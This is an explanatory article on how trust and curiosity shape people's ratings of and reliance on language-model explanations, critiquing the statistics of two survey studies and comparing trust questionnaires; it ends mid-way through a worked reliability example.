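# How trust and curiosity affect people's reliance on explanations from language models, and how studies measure and control for them

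## What do trust, curiosity and reliance mean in a study of explanations?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually give reasons along with their answers. Researchers in human-computer interaction and in explainable AI, the field that tries to make automated decisions understandable to people, study whether those reasons help readers. They usually show people an explanation, then ask for ratings or observe what they do next. But two people can react quite differently to the same explanation if one already trusts the chatbot more or is more curious about the reason. Researchers who ignore trust and curiosity can miss an effect of the explanation, or mistake a difference between readers for an effect of the explanation.

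A taxpayer who normally gets her refund within a month has waited two months this year. She asks the tax authority's chatbot why her refund is delayed. The chatbot replies that the authority has not finished validating her return because her income statement for March is missing, and that her case will move forward once she sends it. This example is adapted from *Selecting the Right LLM for eGov Explanations* (Limonad, Fournier and colleagues, 2025), in which people rated four language models' explanations of tax-refund decisions.

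### What the model is explaining

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a survey of what philosophy and psychology can offer the field, treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. The taxpayer's case raises two such questions, why the refund is late and why the model produced that particular reply. She has learned nothing about the second. The model may have picked up the gap from the authority's records, or it may have produced a likely-sounding reason because missing documents often hold up tax returns. The reply would look the same either way.

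Miller marks the difference with the word "justification", which means grounds for thinking a decision good and need not describe how anyone reached it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, use "explanation" similarly loosely, to mean the details that support a model's answer, whether or not they reflect how the model arrived at it. In this sense, a model explanation is text in which a language model gives reasons for an answer or outcome.

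In the refund case, the tax authority made the decision, not the language model. *How well can a large language model explain business processes* (2024), the source of the rating scale that Limonad and colleagues adapted, therefore departs from the usual standard in explainable AI. It evaluates whether an explanation is true to the condition it explains, such as the delay, rather than to an underlying predictive model. Readers rate the explanation's perceived fidelity (how complete and truthful it seems, and whether it gives the causes) and its perceived interpretability (how clear, compact and understandable it seems). In both studies, participants could compare the explanation with a reference version from the researchers, which a real taxpayer would not have.

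She has one way to test the reply, but she has to act on it first. In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out that a sound explanation carries a kind of guarantee. If a bank refuses a loan for lack of collateral and the applicant then provides collateral, the bank should reverse its refusal. Likewise, if the March statement is the real obstacle, sending it should allow the refund to proceed.

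### Rating, trusting and relying

After a participant reads the model's reply, a researcher could record how good the participant thinks it is, whether she trusts the model, or whether she does what the reply suggests. Researchers may be tempted to measure one of these and report the result as if it were another.

In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines, Lee and See (2004) give the standard definition of trust. They define it as an attitude, specifically the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, still count this among the most cited definitions. Reliance is a behaviour. The taxpayer relies on the model if she adopts its answer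 or acts on it, here by sending the statement.

Suppose she finds the reply clear and complete but has never trusted a chatbot about money. She rates it 6 out of 7 but phones the tax office instead, so her rating is high even though she neither trusts the reply nor relies on it. Her brother, who has a similar delay, trusts the chatbot because it was right about his return last year. But he finds this reply muddled, and he can't act on it anyway because his employer has lost the statement. A neighbour thinks the reply is vague and the chatbot is unreliable, but he uploads the document just in case, because his deadline is tomorrow and the phone line is closed.

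Studies have found gaps like these. Everett and colleagues describe research in which people report trusting an AI system and then do not use it. They also describe a cross-cultural study in which people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much on the advice of either. High satisfaction ratings can also mislead. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines satisfaction with an explanation as the degree to which users feel that they understand, and that feeling can be wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that users may be satisfied with a misleading explanation if it fits what they want to hear.

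Lee and See explain the gap between trust and reliance with a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. The taxpayer believes that the chatbot has access to the authority's records, so she trusts it, meaning she expects it to be right. She then decides to send the statement, and sends it if she can find it. Time pressure, workload, self-confidence and effort can break or bypass this chain, so trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Other researchers define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or even as the act of relying. Lee and See resist this because it confuses trust with the other causes of behaviour. A purely behavioural definition would count the neighbour with the deadline as trusting.

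Some philosophers argue that real trust presupposes good will or commitment on the other side, so a person can only rely on a chatbot, as one relies on a chair. Everett and colleagues answer that people may treat AI as something to trust whether or not they are right to, and cite participants who found "I trust the AI" a natural thing to say but not "I trust the moon". That answer is enough for a study of attitudes, which can examine people's trust in AI even if that trust is philosophically mistaken.

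More reliance is not always better. Overreliance means adopting the model's answer when it is wrong, such as sending the March statement when the real obstacle is an officer's query about medical deductions. Appropriate reliance means adopting the answer when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Someone who rejects every answer avoids overreliance but also gets no benefit from the model. Lee and See give an example of each failure from older technology. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In an experiment with 308 people, Kim and colleagues found that adding an explanation to a language model's answer increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers,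 which would have counted as a success if they had measured only how often people accepted an answer.

Overreliance also differs from overtrust, Lee and See's word for trust that exceeds what a system can do. Suppose the chatbot is right nine times in ten and the taxpayer trusts it exactly that much. She does not overtrust it, but she will still overrely on it when it is wrong if nothing in the reply reveals the error.

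Records of ordinary conversations show only behaviour. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) sorted users' replies in 489,283 pairs of chatbot answer and user reply, and labelled the relevant replies as accepting, checking or challenging. They caution that these labels do not reveal private trust. A taxpayer who asks "Are you sure?" may doubt the chatbot, or may believe it and want to be thorough. If she instead phones the tax office to check and then continues the chat, the transcript may well show acceptance.

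### Where trust comes from

The most widely used classification of trust in automation, by Hoff and Bashir, divides it into three kinds according to how it arises. *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (2024), a paper on AI tools for programmers, describes all three. Dispositional trust, also called propensity to trust, is a person's enduring tendency to trust automation. Situational trust depends on the occasion, including the system's complexity, the task's difficulty, and the person's mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from knowledge and experience. Some of it exists before the first use, based on the system's reputation or experience with similar systems, and the rest develops as the person uses the system.

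The taxpayer may be wary of machines in general (dispositional trust). She may still be more inclined to rely on one tonight because tax forms make her feel stupid (situational trust), and the tax authority's good reputation may reassure her (initial learned trust). If the chatbot then gets two dates wrong, her dynamic learned trust will fall, but her general wariness may not change.

In *Do you still trust me?* (Gibson, Alarcon and colleagues, 2020), 49 students repeatedly lent money to a human or robot partner who ran a virtual maze and promised to pay them back. The partner kept the promise for three rounds and then broke it. Averaged over both kinds of partner, trust ratings rose by about 0.27 a round and then dropped by about 1.06 at the first broken promise. The students' dispositional trust helped to predict how their ratings changed. Earlier work that the paper reviews suggests that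 disposition matters most before people have any experience of a system, which is roughly the position of a participant who fills in a questionnaire after reading one or two explanations from an unfamiliar model.

### Wanting to know why

Curiosity is the desire to know the reason for an outcome. Hoffman and colleagues, who draw on the psychologists Berlyne and Loewenstein, trace it to a gap in knowledge that the person has noticed. Novelty, surprise and incongruity provoke curiosity because they show people that they are missing something. So does an event that people expected to make sense but find confusing. The taxpayer is used to a refund within a month, so the second month of silence bothers her. A first-time filer may have no idea how long refunds take and not notice anything odd. An accountant who already knows about this year's backlog has no gap to fill. All three could read the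 same reply, but only the taxpayer would be curious about what it says.

Expectation also shapes what counts as an answer. Miller argues that people usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and often leave the alternative unstated. A reply about the backlog may satisfy the taxpayer if she is asking why the money didn't come within a month, as it did last year. It won't satisfy her if she is thinking of a colleague who filed on the same day and already has the money, because the backlog affected both of them.

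What the person is curious about also matters. Hoffman and colleagues are mainly interested in curiosity about the AI system, including what it just did and what it will do next. The business-process study concerns curiosity about the problem instead. The taxpayer's curiosity is of this second kind, because she wants to know about her refund and may not care how a language model works.

Curiosity can be a lasting trait or a passing state. Some people want to know the reason for nearly everything, while others become curious when something goes wrong and stop once they have an answer. Hoffman and colleagues think that general personality questionnaires, with items about liking to discover new places, barely apply to a person using a particular AI system. They count among these the need for cognition scale, which measures how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking. Researchers often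 measure need for cognition in place of curiosity, but a person can easily have either one without the other. For example, someone who does logic puzzles for fun may not care why a $40 refund is late.

### Covariate, moderator or mediator

Now suppose that researchers compare two versions of the chatbot's reply. The short one names the missing statement, and the long one adds the dated steps of the case so far. Half of the readers are trusting and half are wary, and everyone rates the fidelity of one version from 1 to 7. (The numbers that follow are invented.)

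Trusting readers might rate the short version of an explanation 5 and the long version 6, while wary readers rate them 4 and 5. Both groups rate the long version one point higher. Trust is then useful as a covariate, a background factor that researchers measure and include in the analysis. Including it accounts for some of the variation in ratings, which makes the one-point difference easier to detect.

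Or wary readers might give both versions a 4, while trusting readers give the short one a 4 and the long one a 6. The average gain is still one point, but the dated steps add nothing for half the readers and two points for the other half. Here trust is a moderator, a factor that changes the size or direction of another factor's effect.

The third possibility is that the dated steps make people trust the chatbot more, and that this trust raises their ratings. Trust would then be a mediator, a factor through which the effect passes. If the researchers measure trust after people have read the reply and then adjust for it as a background variable, they remove part of the effect they are trying to measure.

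The two studies behind the refund example leave it partly open whether trust and curiosity are covariates or moderators. *How well can a large language model explain business processes* introduces them as "potential background factors (covariates) or moderators", out of concern that volunteers' interest in the explanations might obscure the main effect. Limonad and colleagues call them potential moderating factors in one place and covariates in another. In Lee and See's chain, trust comes between beliefs and intentions, as a mediator would. Distinguishing between kinds of trust helps clarify its role. Dispositional trust exists before the explanation and is unlikely to result from it, so it is a natural covariate or moderator. Dynamic learned trust can change with every reply, so it could be a mediator.

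Curiosity raises the same problem, since an explanation can satisfy or stifle it. Hoffman and colleagues list several things that can stifle curiosity, including too much detail, too many unresolved points, and a system that makes it hard to ask questions.

Trust and curiosity may also affect each other. Sreedharan and colleagues observe that people ask for fewer explanations from those they trust, even when they find the other person's behaviour baffling. This is a remark about human relationships, not an experimental result, and the opposite is also conceivable, since there is little point in questioning a source one thinks worthless. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants were more confident in their own final answer and less likely to ask a follow-up question when the model's answer came with an explanation, sources or both. The extra material may have filled the gap in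 their knowledge, or it may have made further questions seem unnecessary. Asking, like relying, is a behaviour, and a person can want to know something without asking. A taxpayer who trusts the authority may be puzzled by the delay but not ask about it, and a researcher who measured her curiosity by counting her questions would mistake high trust for low curiosity.

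## What have studies that measured both trust and curiosity found?

At least two studies have asked people to rate explanations from language models and to report their trust and curiosity in the same survey. The first was about business processes. The second, by Limonad and colleagues, was about tax refunds and took its rating scale from the first. In both, ratings were closely tied to trust and much more loosely tied to curiosity. The researchers also concluded from the first study that giving a model more knowledge makes its explanations seem better mainly to readers who trust it and want to know the reason, but their published results do not show this.

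### Late pizzas, parking fines and loan offers

The business-process study built on an earlier demonstration that involved no human readers. In *Why are my Pizzas late?*, Fahland, Fournier and colleagues simulated 10,000 orders in a pizza kitchen that compensates customers when a delivery is too late, then asked ChatGPT which activities affected the decision to compensate. When they gave it the sequence of activities, ChatGPT listed everything that came before the decision. When they instead described the causal links between the activities' timing, it left out kneading the dough and fetching the sauce. Leaving out the sauce makes sense because fetching it took 7 to 17 minutes in the simulation, while the toppings could take 45.

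Fahland and colleagues also tried feature importance, a standard explainable AI tool that scores how much each property of a case helps a program predict the outcome. The number of toppings scored 0.998 and the type of dough 0.002, but the researchers point out that the dough could still have a causal effect.

The same five researchers then tested whether readers would rate explanations differently depending on what the model knew. They had GPT-4 write explanations of late pizzas, slow parking fines and loan offers, and for each case they compared two versions:

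| Case | Version with less knowledge | Version with more knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Late pizzas | feature importance | feature importance and process |
| Parking fines | feature importance and process | feature importance, process and causes |
| Loan offers | process | process and causes |

"Process" here means the order in which activities follow each other. The parking case shows what causal information might add to that. When a car is parked on a sidewalk or crosswalk, the officer submits an extended fine and calls a tow truck. In a record of the sequence, these look like consecutive steps, so a reader could think one has to wait for the other. According to the causal model, neither depends on the other and they can happen at the same time.

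The paper is inconsistent about which parking-fines group had the causal knowledge. The table above follows the paper's design table. Only that version fits the researchers' summary that added knowledge raised perceived fidelity and lowered perceived interpretability in every case.

The volunteers were graduate students in computer science at Eindhoven University of Technology, employees of IBM Research and members of a Reddit forum for surveys. The researchers analysed 47 responses. Participants saw each explanation beside a reference version. They could not ask the model questions, because a conversation would have given each of them a different text to rate.

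The researchers acknowledge that they made each comparison in only one case. For example, they tested what process knowledge adds to feature importance only in the pizza case, so the results don't show whether it would add the same to an explanation of a loan. They limited the number of combinations for practical reasons, and they ran GPT-4 once, without training it for the task.

### The questions about trust and curiosity

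The researchers in this study defined curiosity as the desire to know the reason for a condition, such as a late pizza, and trust as "an attitude toward the LLM that affects reliance on its explanations". They called both "background factors" because they are qualities people bring to the explanation, not qualities of its text.

Each factor had three statements. For trust they were:

- "I have confidence in the explanations generated by the LLM tool."
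- "I find the LLM tool to be highly reliable and accurate consistently."
- "I feel secure in relying on the LLM tool for correct explanations."

In the terms of the previous section, these statements are closer to learned trust than to dispositional trust, which is a general readiness to trust machines. A person who has never used the tool could hardly say whether it is consistently accurate. Participants responded to the statements after they had read the explanation.

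The researchers chose the statements by card sorting. They wrote 40 statements, five for each of eight concepts. Six make up fidelity and interpretability, and the other two are trust and curiosity. Fifteen judges, five in each of three rounds, sorted the statements by concept. After each round, the researchers reworded statements that most judges had misplaced, and at the end they kept the best three for each concept.

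Judges put the final trust and curiosity statements in the intended category 96% of the time, the highest rate on the scale. For comprehensibility, which is part of interpretability, the rate was 47%. Judges assigned one comprehensibility statement to clarity more often than to comprehensibility, but the researchers kept it because its wording matched their definition, and they report that the survey responses later supported this choice. Survey answers were also consistent within the trust and curiosity sets, with reliabilities of 0.90 for trust and 0.92 for curiosity, where 1 would mean perfect consistency.

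The judges nearly always recognised trust statements as being about trust, but some also sorted statements about the quality of the explanation under trust. A third of the judges put one statement about soundness (how truthful the explanation is) there, 13% put another soundness statement there, and 20% put a statement about comprehensibility there. It is difficult to call an explanation truthful without also expressing confidence in it. If trust predicts fidelity, part of the reason may be that readers have answered nearly the same question twice.

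### What changed when the researchers added trust and curiosity

The researchers first compared the two versions in each case without considering trust or curiosity. For parking fines, readers found the version with causal knowledge harder to understand, with an average interpretability of 2.56 against 3.63 for the other version. There was no statistically significant difference in fidelity for parking fines, or in either measure for loan offers.

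They then added trust and curiosity to the analysis, and all four results for parking fines and loan offers became significant. The largest change was in the interpretability of the loan explanations. The test statistic, F, which is around 1 when groups differ only by chance, rose from 0.058 to 10.56. The researchers interpreted this as a substantial effect of the added knowledge that appeared once they controlled for trust and curiosity, and they described the effect as moderated by both.

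They used analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), which compares group averages after allowing for differences on one or more covariates. In an invented example using the tax chatbot's reply, readers of the long version rate it 5.0 on average, and readers of the short version rate it 4.6. But the long version's readers happen to be slightly more trusting, with an average trust score of 4.4, compared with 4.0 for the other group. Among people who read the same version, each extra point of trust goes with a rating half a point higher.

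Average trust across both groups is 4.2, and readers of the long version are 0.2 above it. ANCOVA therefore subtracts 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 from their average rating and adds 0.1 to the other group's. The adjusted averages are 4.9 and 4.7, so the gap shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2. Half of the original gap arose because more trusting people happened to read the long version.

With trust and curiosity both included, the formula behind the method is:

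rating = overall average + effect of the version + b₁ × (trust − average trust) + b₂ × (curiosity − average curiosity) + leftover variation

Here b₁ and b₂ are the number of rating points that go with one extra point of trust or curiosity.

Covariates reduce the leftover variation even when the groups are perfectly balanced. In the loan case, they reduced the standard error of each group's average fidelity, which measures how uncertain the average is, from 0.21 to 0.14. Without covariates, the researchers would have needed more than twice as many participants to get the same improvement, since (0.21 / 0.14)² = 2.25.

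So adding covariates can reveal a real effect that did not show up without them, but whether that happened here is an open question.

### What the reported F values test

To test the effect of the added knowledge on its own, a researcher fits the formula with and without the effect of the version and checks how much worse the fit is without it. Both fits include trust and curiosity, so neither can account for the difference. A researcher can also compare the whole formula with simply guessing that everyone gives the overall average rating. That comparison also produces an F, which will be large if any part of the formula predicts ratings, including trust.

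The F values in the business-process study are of this second kind, because they come from tests of the version, trust and curiosity together. The researchers report them as F(3,44), where the first number is the number of terms tested. Comparing the two versions alone takes only one term, and the first number is 1 in the analysis without covariates.

The effect sizes confirm this. The researchers report eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that the tested terms account for. One can calculate it from F by multiplying F by the number of tested terms, then dividing the result by itself plus the second number in the brackets. For the fidelity of the loan explanations, where F is 19.16, this gives:

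(3 × 19.16) / (3 × 19.16 + 43) = 0.572

The published figure is also 0.572. In the pizza case, an F of 7.60 gives 0.347, which also matches the published figure. These calculations use 43 degrees of freedom, the correct number for 47 responses and four estimated quantities, so the printed 44 looks like a small slip. The effect sizes are therefore for the whole formula, and they would be large even if the extra knowledge had made no difference, as long as trust predicted ratings.

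Trust predicted both fidelity and interpretability. In the loan case, trust tested separately had an eta squared of 0.54 for fidelity and 0.42 for interpretability, while curiosity had 0.13 for fidelity. The whole formula reached 0.572 for fidelity and 0.424 for interpretability, which left little for the added knowledge to explain.

After the adjustment, the loan explanation with causal knowledge averaged 3.27 for interpretability and the one without it averaged 3.31. This is the comparison with the F of 10.56, but a difference of 0.04 is not a substantial effect. The adjustment also reversed the direction of the difference, as the unadjusted averages were 3.31 with causal knowledge and 3.25 without.

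The last two columns below are a rough recalculation of the effect of the added knowledge alone, based on the published averages and standard errors. They do not appear in the paper. The ratio is the difference divided by its standard error, and by convention a ratio of about 2 or more counts as statistically significant. The last column is an estimate of eta squared.

| Rating | Less knowledge | More knowledge | Reported eta squared | Ratio (approximate) | Eta squared for added knowledge (approximate) |
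|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking fines, fidelity | 3.31 | 3.62 | 0.204 | 1.1 | 0.03 |
| Parking fines, interpretability | 3.73 | 2.45 | 0.407 | 5.2 | 0.38 |
| Loan offers, fidelity | 3.65 | 4.02 | 0.572 | 1.9 | 0.08 |
| Loan offers, interpretability | 3.31 | 3.27 | 0.424 | 0.2 | 0.00 |

The calculation is approximate because it treats the two adjusted averages as independent, which is not quite true, and because the published figures are rounded. But only one of these four differences is clear, and it was already clear before adjusting for trust and curiosity. In the pizza case, fidelity averaged 4.46 with process knowledge and 3.84 without, which is a borderline difference, and the difference in interpretability was smaller and not clear. One borderline result among six comparisons is weak evidence, because even if the added knowledge had no effect and the comparisons were independent,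 there would be roughly a one in four chance that at least one would pass the usual threshold.

The added knowledge may well have increased perceived fidelity, which rose in all three cases, but the study is too small to tell. A study with 47 people can easily miss a moderate effect. For parking fines, the true difference in fidelity would have had to be nearly 0.8 of a point for a study of this size to have a good chance of detecting it.

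The evidence that interpretability fell for parking fines is much stronger. The researchers had expected more knowledge to improve both ratings, and they warn others about the trade-off. They suggest that telling the model to keep its explanation to two or three sentences might help. They had already tried such an instruction in their software but left it out of the experiment to keep the model's settings the same throughout. Readers may therefore have disliked the explanation's length rather than the causal knowledge in it.

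### Why this does not show moderation

Even with the right F, the researchers could not have shown that trust moderates the effect of added knowledge, because b₁ in the formula above is the same for readers of both versions. The formula therefore assumes that the better version gains as much among wary readers as among trusting ones. Testing whether the gain differs requires an interaction term, which lets the effect of the version vary with trust. Neither study reports one. In the business-process paper, "interaction" refers to fidelity and interpretability moving in opposite directions.

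The researchers nevertheless conclude that the gain in fidelity "may diminish entirely when the user has low trust in the LLM", and may also be smaller when the user is less curious. This could be true, since someone who believes that ChatGPT makes things up may give it no credit for a detailed causal account, and someone who doesn't care why fines are slow may not notice the detail. But one could just as easily argue the reverse, that trusting readers accept any explanation and only wary ones look closely enough to notice a better one.

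What the analysis does show is that people who reported different levels of trust gave different ratings, whichever version they read.

### Four models explain a tax refund

Limonad and colleagues used the same scale to help a government agency choose a language model for its explanations. They had four models explain three decisions about tax refunds: a request to correct and resubmit a return with missing income statements, a refund that was $100 short because of an old debt, and a case that did not seem to be moving. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, IBM's small Granite 3 model and Google's older Flan-UL2. All four are now well behind the leading models, so their ranking is mainly of historical interest.

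The 128 participants each rated two explanations from different models, which gave 256 ratings. They responded to 24 statements on a scale from 1 to 7. Limonad and colleagues recruited them through a European research project and its partners' networks. The researchers concede that this may not count as random sampling but consider the group representative of taxpayers, since 97.7% said they paid taxes. That is weak evidence that the group resembles taxpayers in general. More than three quarters had a graduate education, and 93% rated their digital literacy at 5 or higher.

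The analysis included trust and curiosity as covariates, along with digital literacy and expertise in business processes. All four had the chance to explain differences between readers, and they performed very differently:

| Covariate | Eta squared for fidelity | Eta squared for interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.51 | 0.485 |
| Curiosity | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Digital literacy | 0.003 | 0.003 |
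| Process expertise | 0.000 | 0.004 |

These figures isolate each covariate, unlike the ones for the whole formula. An eta squared of 0.51 means trust accounts for about half of the variation in fidelity ratings that the other terms leave unexplained. This is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.7 between trust and the ratings when the other terms are held constant. The corresponding correlation for curiosity is about 0.15, which is statistically significant but would hardly be noticeable when comparing two readers. The other two covariates made no detectable difference.

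Eta squared is never negative, so these values alone do not show whether curious readers gave higher or lower ratings. Either is possible, since a curious reader may be grateful for an answer or hard to satisfy.

The F reported for the main result, F(7,248), again covers the whole formula, with three terms for comparing the four models and one for each of the four covariates. For fidelity, F was 48.41 and eta squared was 0.577, most of it due to trust. But here the researchers also compared the best and worst models directly. On fidelity, Llama clearly beat Flan, with adjusted averages of 4.95 and 4.18. On interpretability, Granite beat Flan by only 4.55 to 4.30, which did not reach the usual threshold for significance (p < .1). The rough method from the previous table gives ratios of 4.9 and 1.8 for these two differences, which agrees with the researchers' own tests, so it is probably roughly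 right for parking fines and loans too.

The tax study is larger than the first one, and its ranking is better supported, at least for fidelity. But each model wrote only three explanations, one for each decision, so a single explanation that happened to be poor could lower a model's average. The analysis also treats the 256 ratings as if they came from 256 people, although each person gave two.

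### What the link between trust and ratings could mean

The obvious interpretation is that people's trust in language models affects how they rate replies. Someone who trusts the models might read a reply charitably and give it a 6, where a sceptic would give it a 4. Limonad and colleagues lean towards this interpretation when they call trust a factor that influences perceived quality. If this is right, the effect is remarkably strong, because participants could see the researchers' own explanation and could have graded the model's text by how well it matched, whatever they thought of the model.

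But the answer key also makes the reverse plausible. A participant who compares the two texts and sees that the model got everything right may then report confidence in the tool's explanations, in which case the quality of the explanation produced her trust. Both studies asked about trust after people had read the explanation, so trust may have been a mediator, and adjusting for it may have hidden part of the effect.

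The tax study's results hint at this. The adjustment reduced Llama's lead over Flan in average fidelity by about a quarter, from 1.01 points to 0.77. For interpretability, the gap between Granite and Flan shrank by about a third, from 0.37 to 0.25. Flan's weaker explanations may have lowered people's trust as well as their ratings, or slightly warier people may have been assigned to Flan by chance. Nobody can tell which without knowing how much participants trusted language models beforehand.

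The researchers describe trust inconsistently. They treat it as a background factor because, they say, it forms before the interaction. Yet in adapting the concept from earlier work on explainable AI, they describe it as "gaining confidence in the explanations generated by the LLM", and people can only gain confidence in explanations they have seen. Their treatment of curiosity has a similar problem. They left the novelty of an explanation out of their quality ratings because they considered it closely connected with curiosity, even though novelty is a property of the text.

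Another possibility is that some people tend to give high ratings whatever the question. Trust, fidelity and interpretability were all rated on the same kind of scale in the same survey, so a participant who tends to agree with statements would score high on all three. The weak result for curiosity doesn't fully rule this out, even though the survey included curiosity statements too. The analysis measures what curiosity adds after accounting for trust, and trust would already have accounted for most of any general tendency to agree.

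An effect of curiosity may also have been hard to detect. The participants were not waiting for their own refunds, and people who volunteer for a survey about explanations may all be fairly interested in them, in which case curiosity could not explain much of the difference between readers. The stronger result for loan offers, an eta squared of 0.13 for fidelity, is uncertain because it comes from only 47 people.

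Limonad and colleagues' attempt to predict the ratings by computer, because surveys are slow and expensive, gives another sign of how much the ratings depend on the reader's attitude. A statistical model that used the explanation's wording and the reader's digital literacy and process expertise accounted for only about 13% of the variation in fidelity and 12% in interpretability. They also had GPT-4o and Llama impersonate each participant, using details such as gender, education and digital skills, but the simulated ratings had a correlation of at most 0.25 with the real ones. The researchers attribute the weak results to having only about 20 ratings for each explanation, and recommend a study with around 1,000 people who each rate four to six texts. But more data of the same kind may not be enough, because neither method had any information about trust, the one measured characteristic that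 was strongly related to the ratings.

Neither study measured reliance. The third trust statement mentions "relying on the LLM tool", but people who agree with it are only reporting that they feel secure about relying on the tool. The explanations in the tax study gave readers nothing to act on, because the researchers had told the models to leave out any action that the taxpayer needed to take. Neither team deliberately included wrong explanations to see whether trusting readers would accept them.

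## How is trust in a language model measured?

The business-process researchers wrote their own three statements about trust. Other researchers often borrow a questionnaire designed for autopilots or factory machines. Both approaches are common in that researchers usually ask people about their trust instead of observing their behavior. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires.

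Some of these questionnaires measure dispositional trust, which can serve as a background factor. Others measure a participant's judgement of one system, which may depend on the reply the participant has just read.

### Questionnaires from research on automation

The most widely used trust questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a report for the US Air Force Research Laboratory. It is a checklist based on groups of words that people connect with trust. The version published in 2000 has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "The system is dependable". The checklist has several names, including the Trust in Automation Scale and the Trust between People and Automation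 scale, and at least one recent review lists these two as separate questionnaires.

The scale is popular despite weaknesses in how it was developed. The HRI Scale Database (2025), an online catalogue in which experts review questionnaires from research on people and robots, gives it 46% for following good practice. The original paper does not define trust. The researchers tested single words but didn't report how they turned them into statements, and they published no check of reliability or validity. Every statement is about one system, so the score is a judgement of that system. One of the seven trust statements, "I am familiar with the system", could also be true of someone who knows the system well and distrusts it.

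Körber's Trust in Automation questionnaire, published in 2019, has 19 statements in six parts. Four parts cover people's views of how reliable and competent a system is, how understandable and predictable it is, how familiar it is, and what its developers intend. A fifth measures trust directly, with the statements "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system". The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) leaves two statements out of its review because Körber added them after finishing the analysis.

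The remaining part measures propensity to trust. It is the only part that can serve as a background factor, because participants can respond to its three statements without having seen the chatbot. The statements include "Automated systems generally work well" and a warning to be careful with unfamiliar systems. Agreeing with the warning counts against trust.

A longer alternative, by Merritt and colleagues, has six statements such as "My tendency to trust machines is high". In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), participants completed this scale before reading about an AI system, and also reported how readily they trusted other people. Those more inclined to trust machines generally trusted the AI system more, although in one of the paper's studies this link was consistent only when the system performed well. Propensity to trust people was mostly unrelated to trust in the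 system. A general question about whether most people can be trusted would therefore be a poor background measure for a study of chatbots.

Hoffman and colleagues put together a trust scale for explainable AI from older questionnaires. The version in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023) has eight statements and no subscales, with answers on a five-point scale from strong agreement to strong disagreement. One statement reads "The outputs of the [tool] are very predictable", and others concern the tool's speed and whether it does better than a novice. Respondents are judging one system, and they need some experience of it to do so. The taxpayer has read one reply and can't know whether the next would be predictable. Hoffman and colleagues also insist that a measure must pick up mistrust and distrust, but only one of the eight statements is negative, the one about being wary of the tool.

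### Questionnaires for AI and language models

Since 2024, researchers have tested older trust questionnaires on AI and written new ones. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* shortened the Jian checklist to three statements, and *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) retested the Trust in AI Scale, which Choung and colleagues published in 2023. *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models* (De Duro, Veltri and colleagues, 2025) developed the Trust-In-LLMs Index with 1,000 people in the United States. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness* (Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues) tested the PT-LLM-8 scale on 752 users in the United Kingdom. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024) uses a semantic differential, in which people place a system between two opposite words.

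| Questionnaire | Length | Subscales | Sample statement or content | Asks about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short Trust in Automation Scale | 3 | none | "I can trust the AI assistant" | one system |
| Trust-In-LLMs Index | 6 | closeness, reliance | "I tend to trust LLMs more than other people" | language models in general |
| PT-LLM-8 | 8 | none | truthfulness, safety, privacy and five other qualities | the model a person mainly uses |
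| Trust in AI Scale | 11 | human-like trust, functionality trust | "DiscoveryAI is likely reliable" | one named system |
| Semantic differential | 27 | cognitive trust, affective trust | a position between two opposite words | an AI agent |

"Affective" trust is emotional, such as feeling comfortable with a system, while "cognitive" trust is based on a judgement of its competence. The "reliance" subscale of the Trust-In-LLMs Index uses self-reports, so it measures an attitude rather than how much people actually rely on a model.

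PT-LLM-8 measures perceived trustworthiness, which is what people think of a model's qualities. Yankouskaya and colleagues distinguish this from trust, which they describe as a person's willingness to rely on the model. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) makes a similar distinction and also separates both from propensity to trust and from trusting behaviour. Most trust questionnaires mix statements about the system, such as "The system is reliable", with statements about the person's attitude to it, such as "I can trust the system".

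Of the five, only the Trust-In-LLMs Index looks usable as a background factor in a study of an unfamiliar chatbot, because people can answer it beforehand and it names no particular model. However, it can understate beginners' trust. One of its statements is about investing plenty of time in improving one's prompts, and a person who has never written a prompt has to disagree with it, however trusting they are. People who had used language models averaged 14.55, while those who never had averaged 7.42, close to the minimum score of 6. De Duro and colleagues read this as lower trust, but the statement about prompts could explain part of the difference.

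### Reliability, and how to calculate it

A questionnaire is reliable if its results are consistent, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers usually report reliability as Cronbach's alpha, a number based on how far people's answers to the different statements rise and fall together. For a scale with k statements:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score)

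Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose five readers of the refund explanation rate the three statements of the Short Trust in Automation Scale from 1 to 7 (the ratings are invented):

| Reader | "I am confident in the AI assistant" | "The AI assistant is reliable" | "I can trust the AI assistant" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
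| C | 4 | 5 | 4 | 13 |
| D | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
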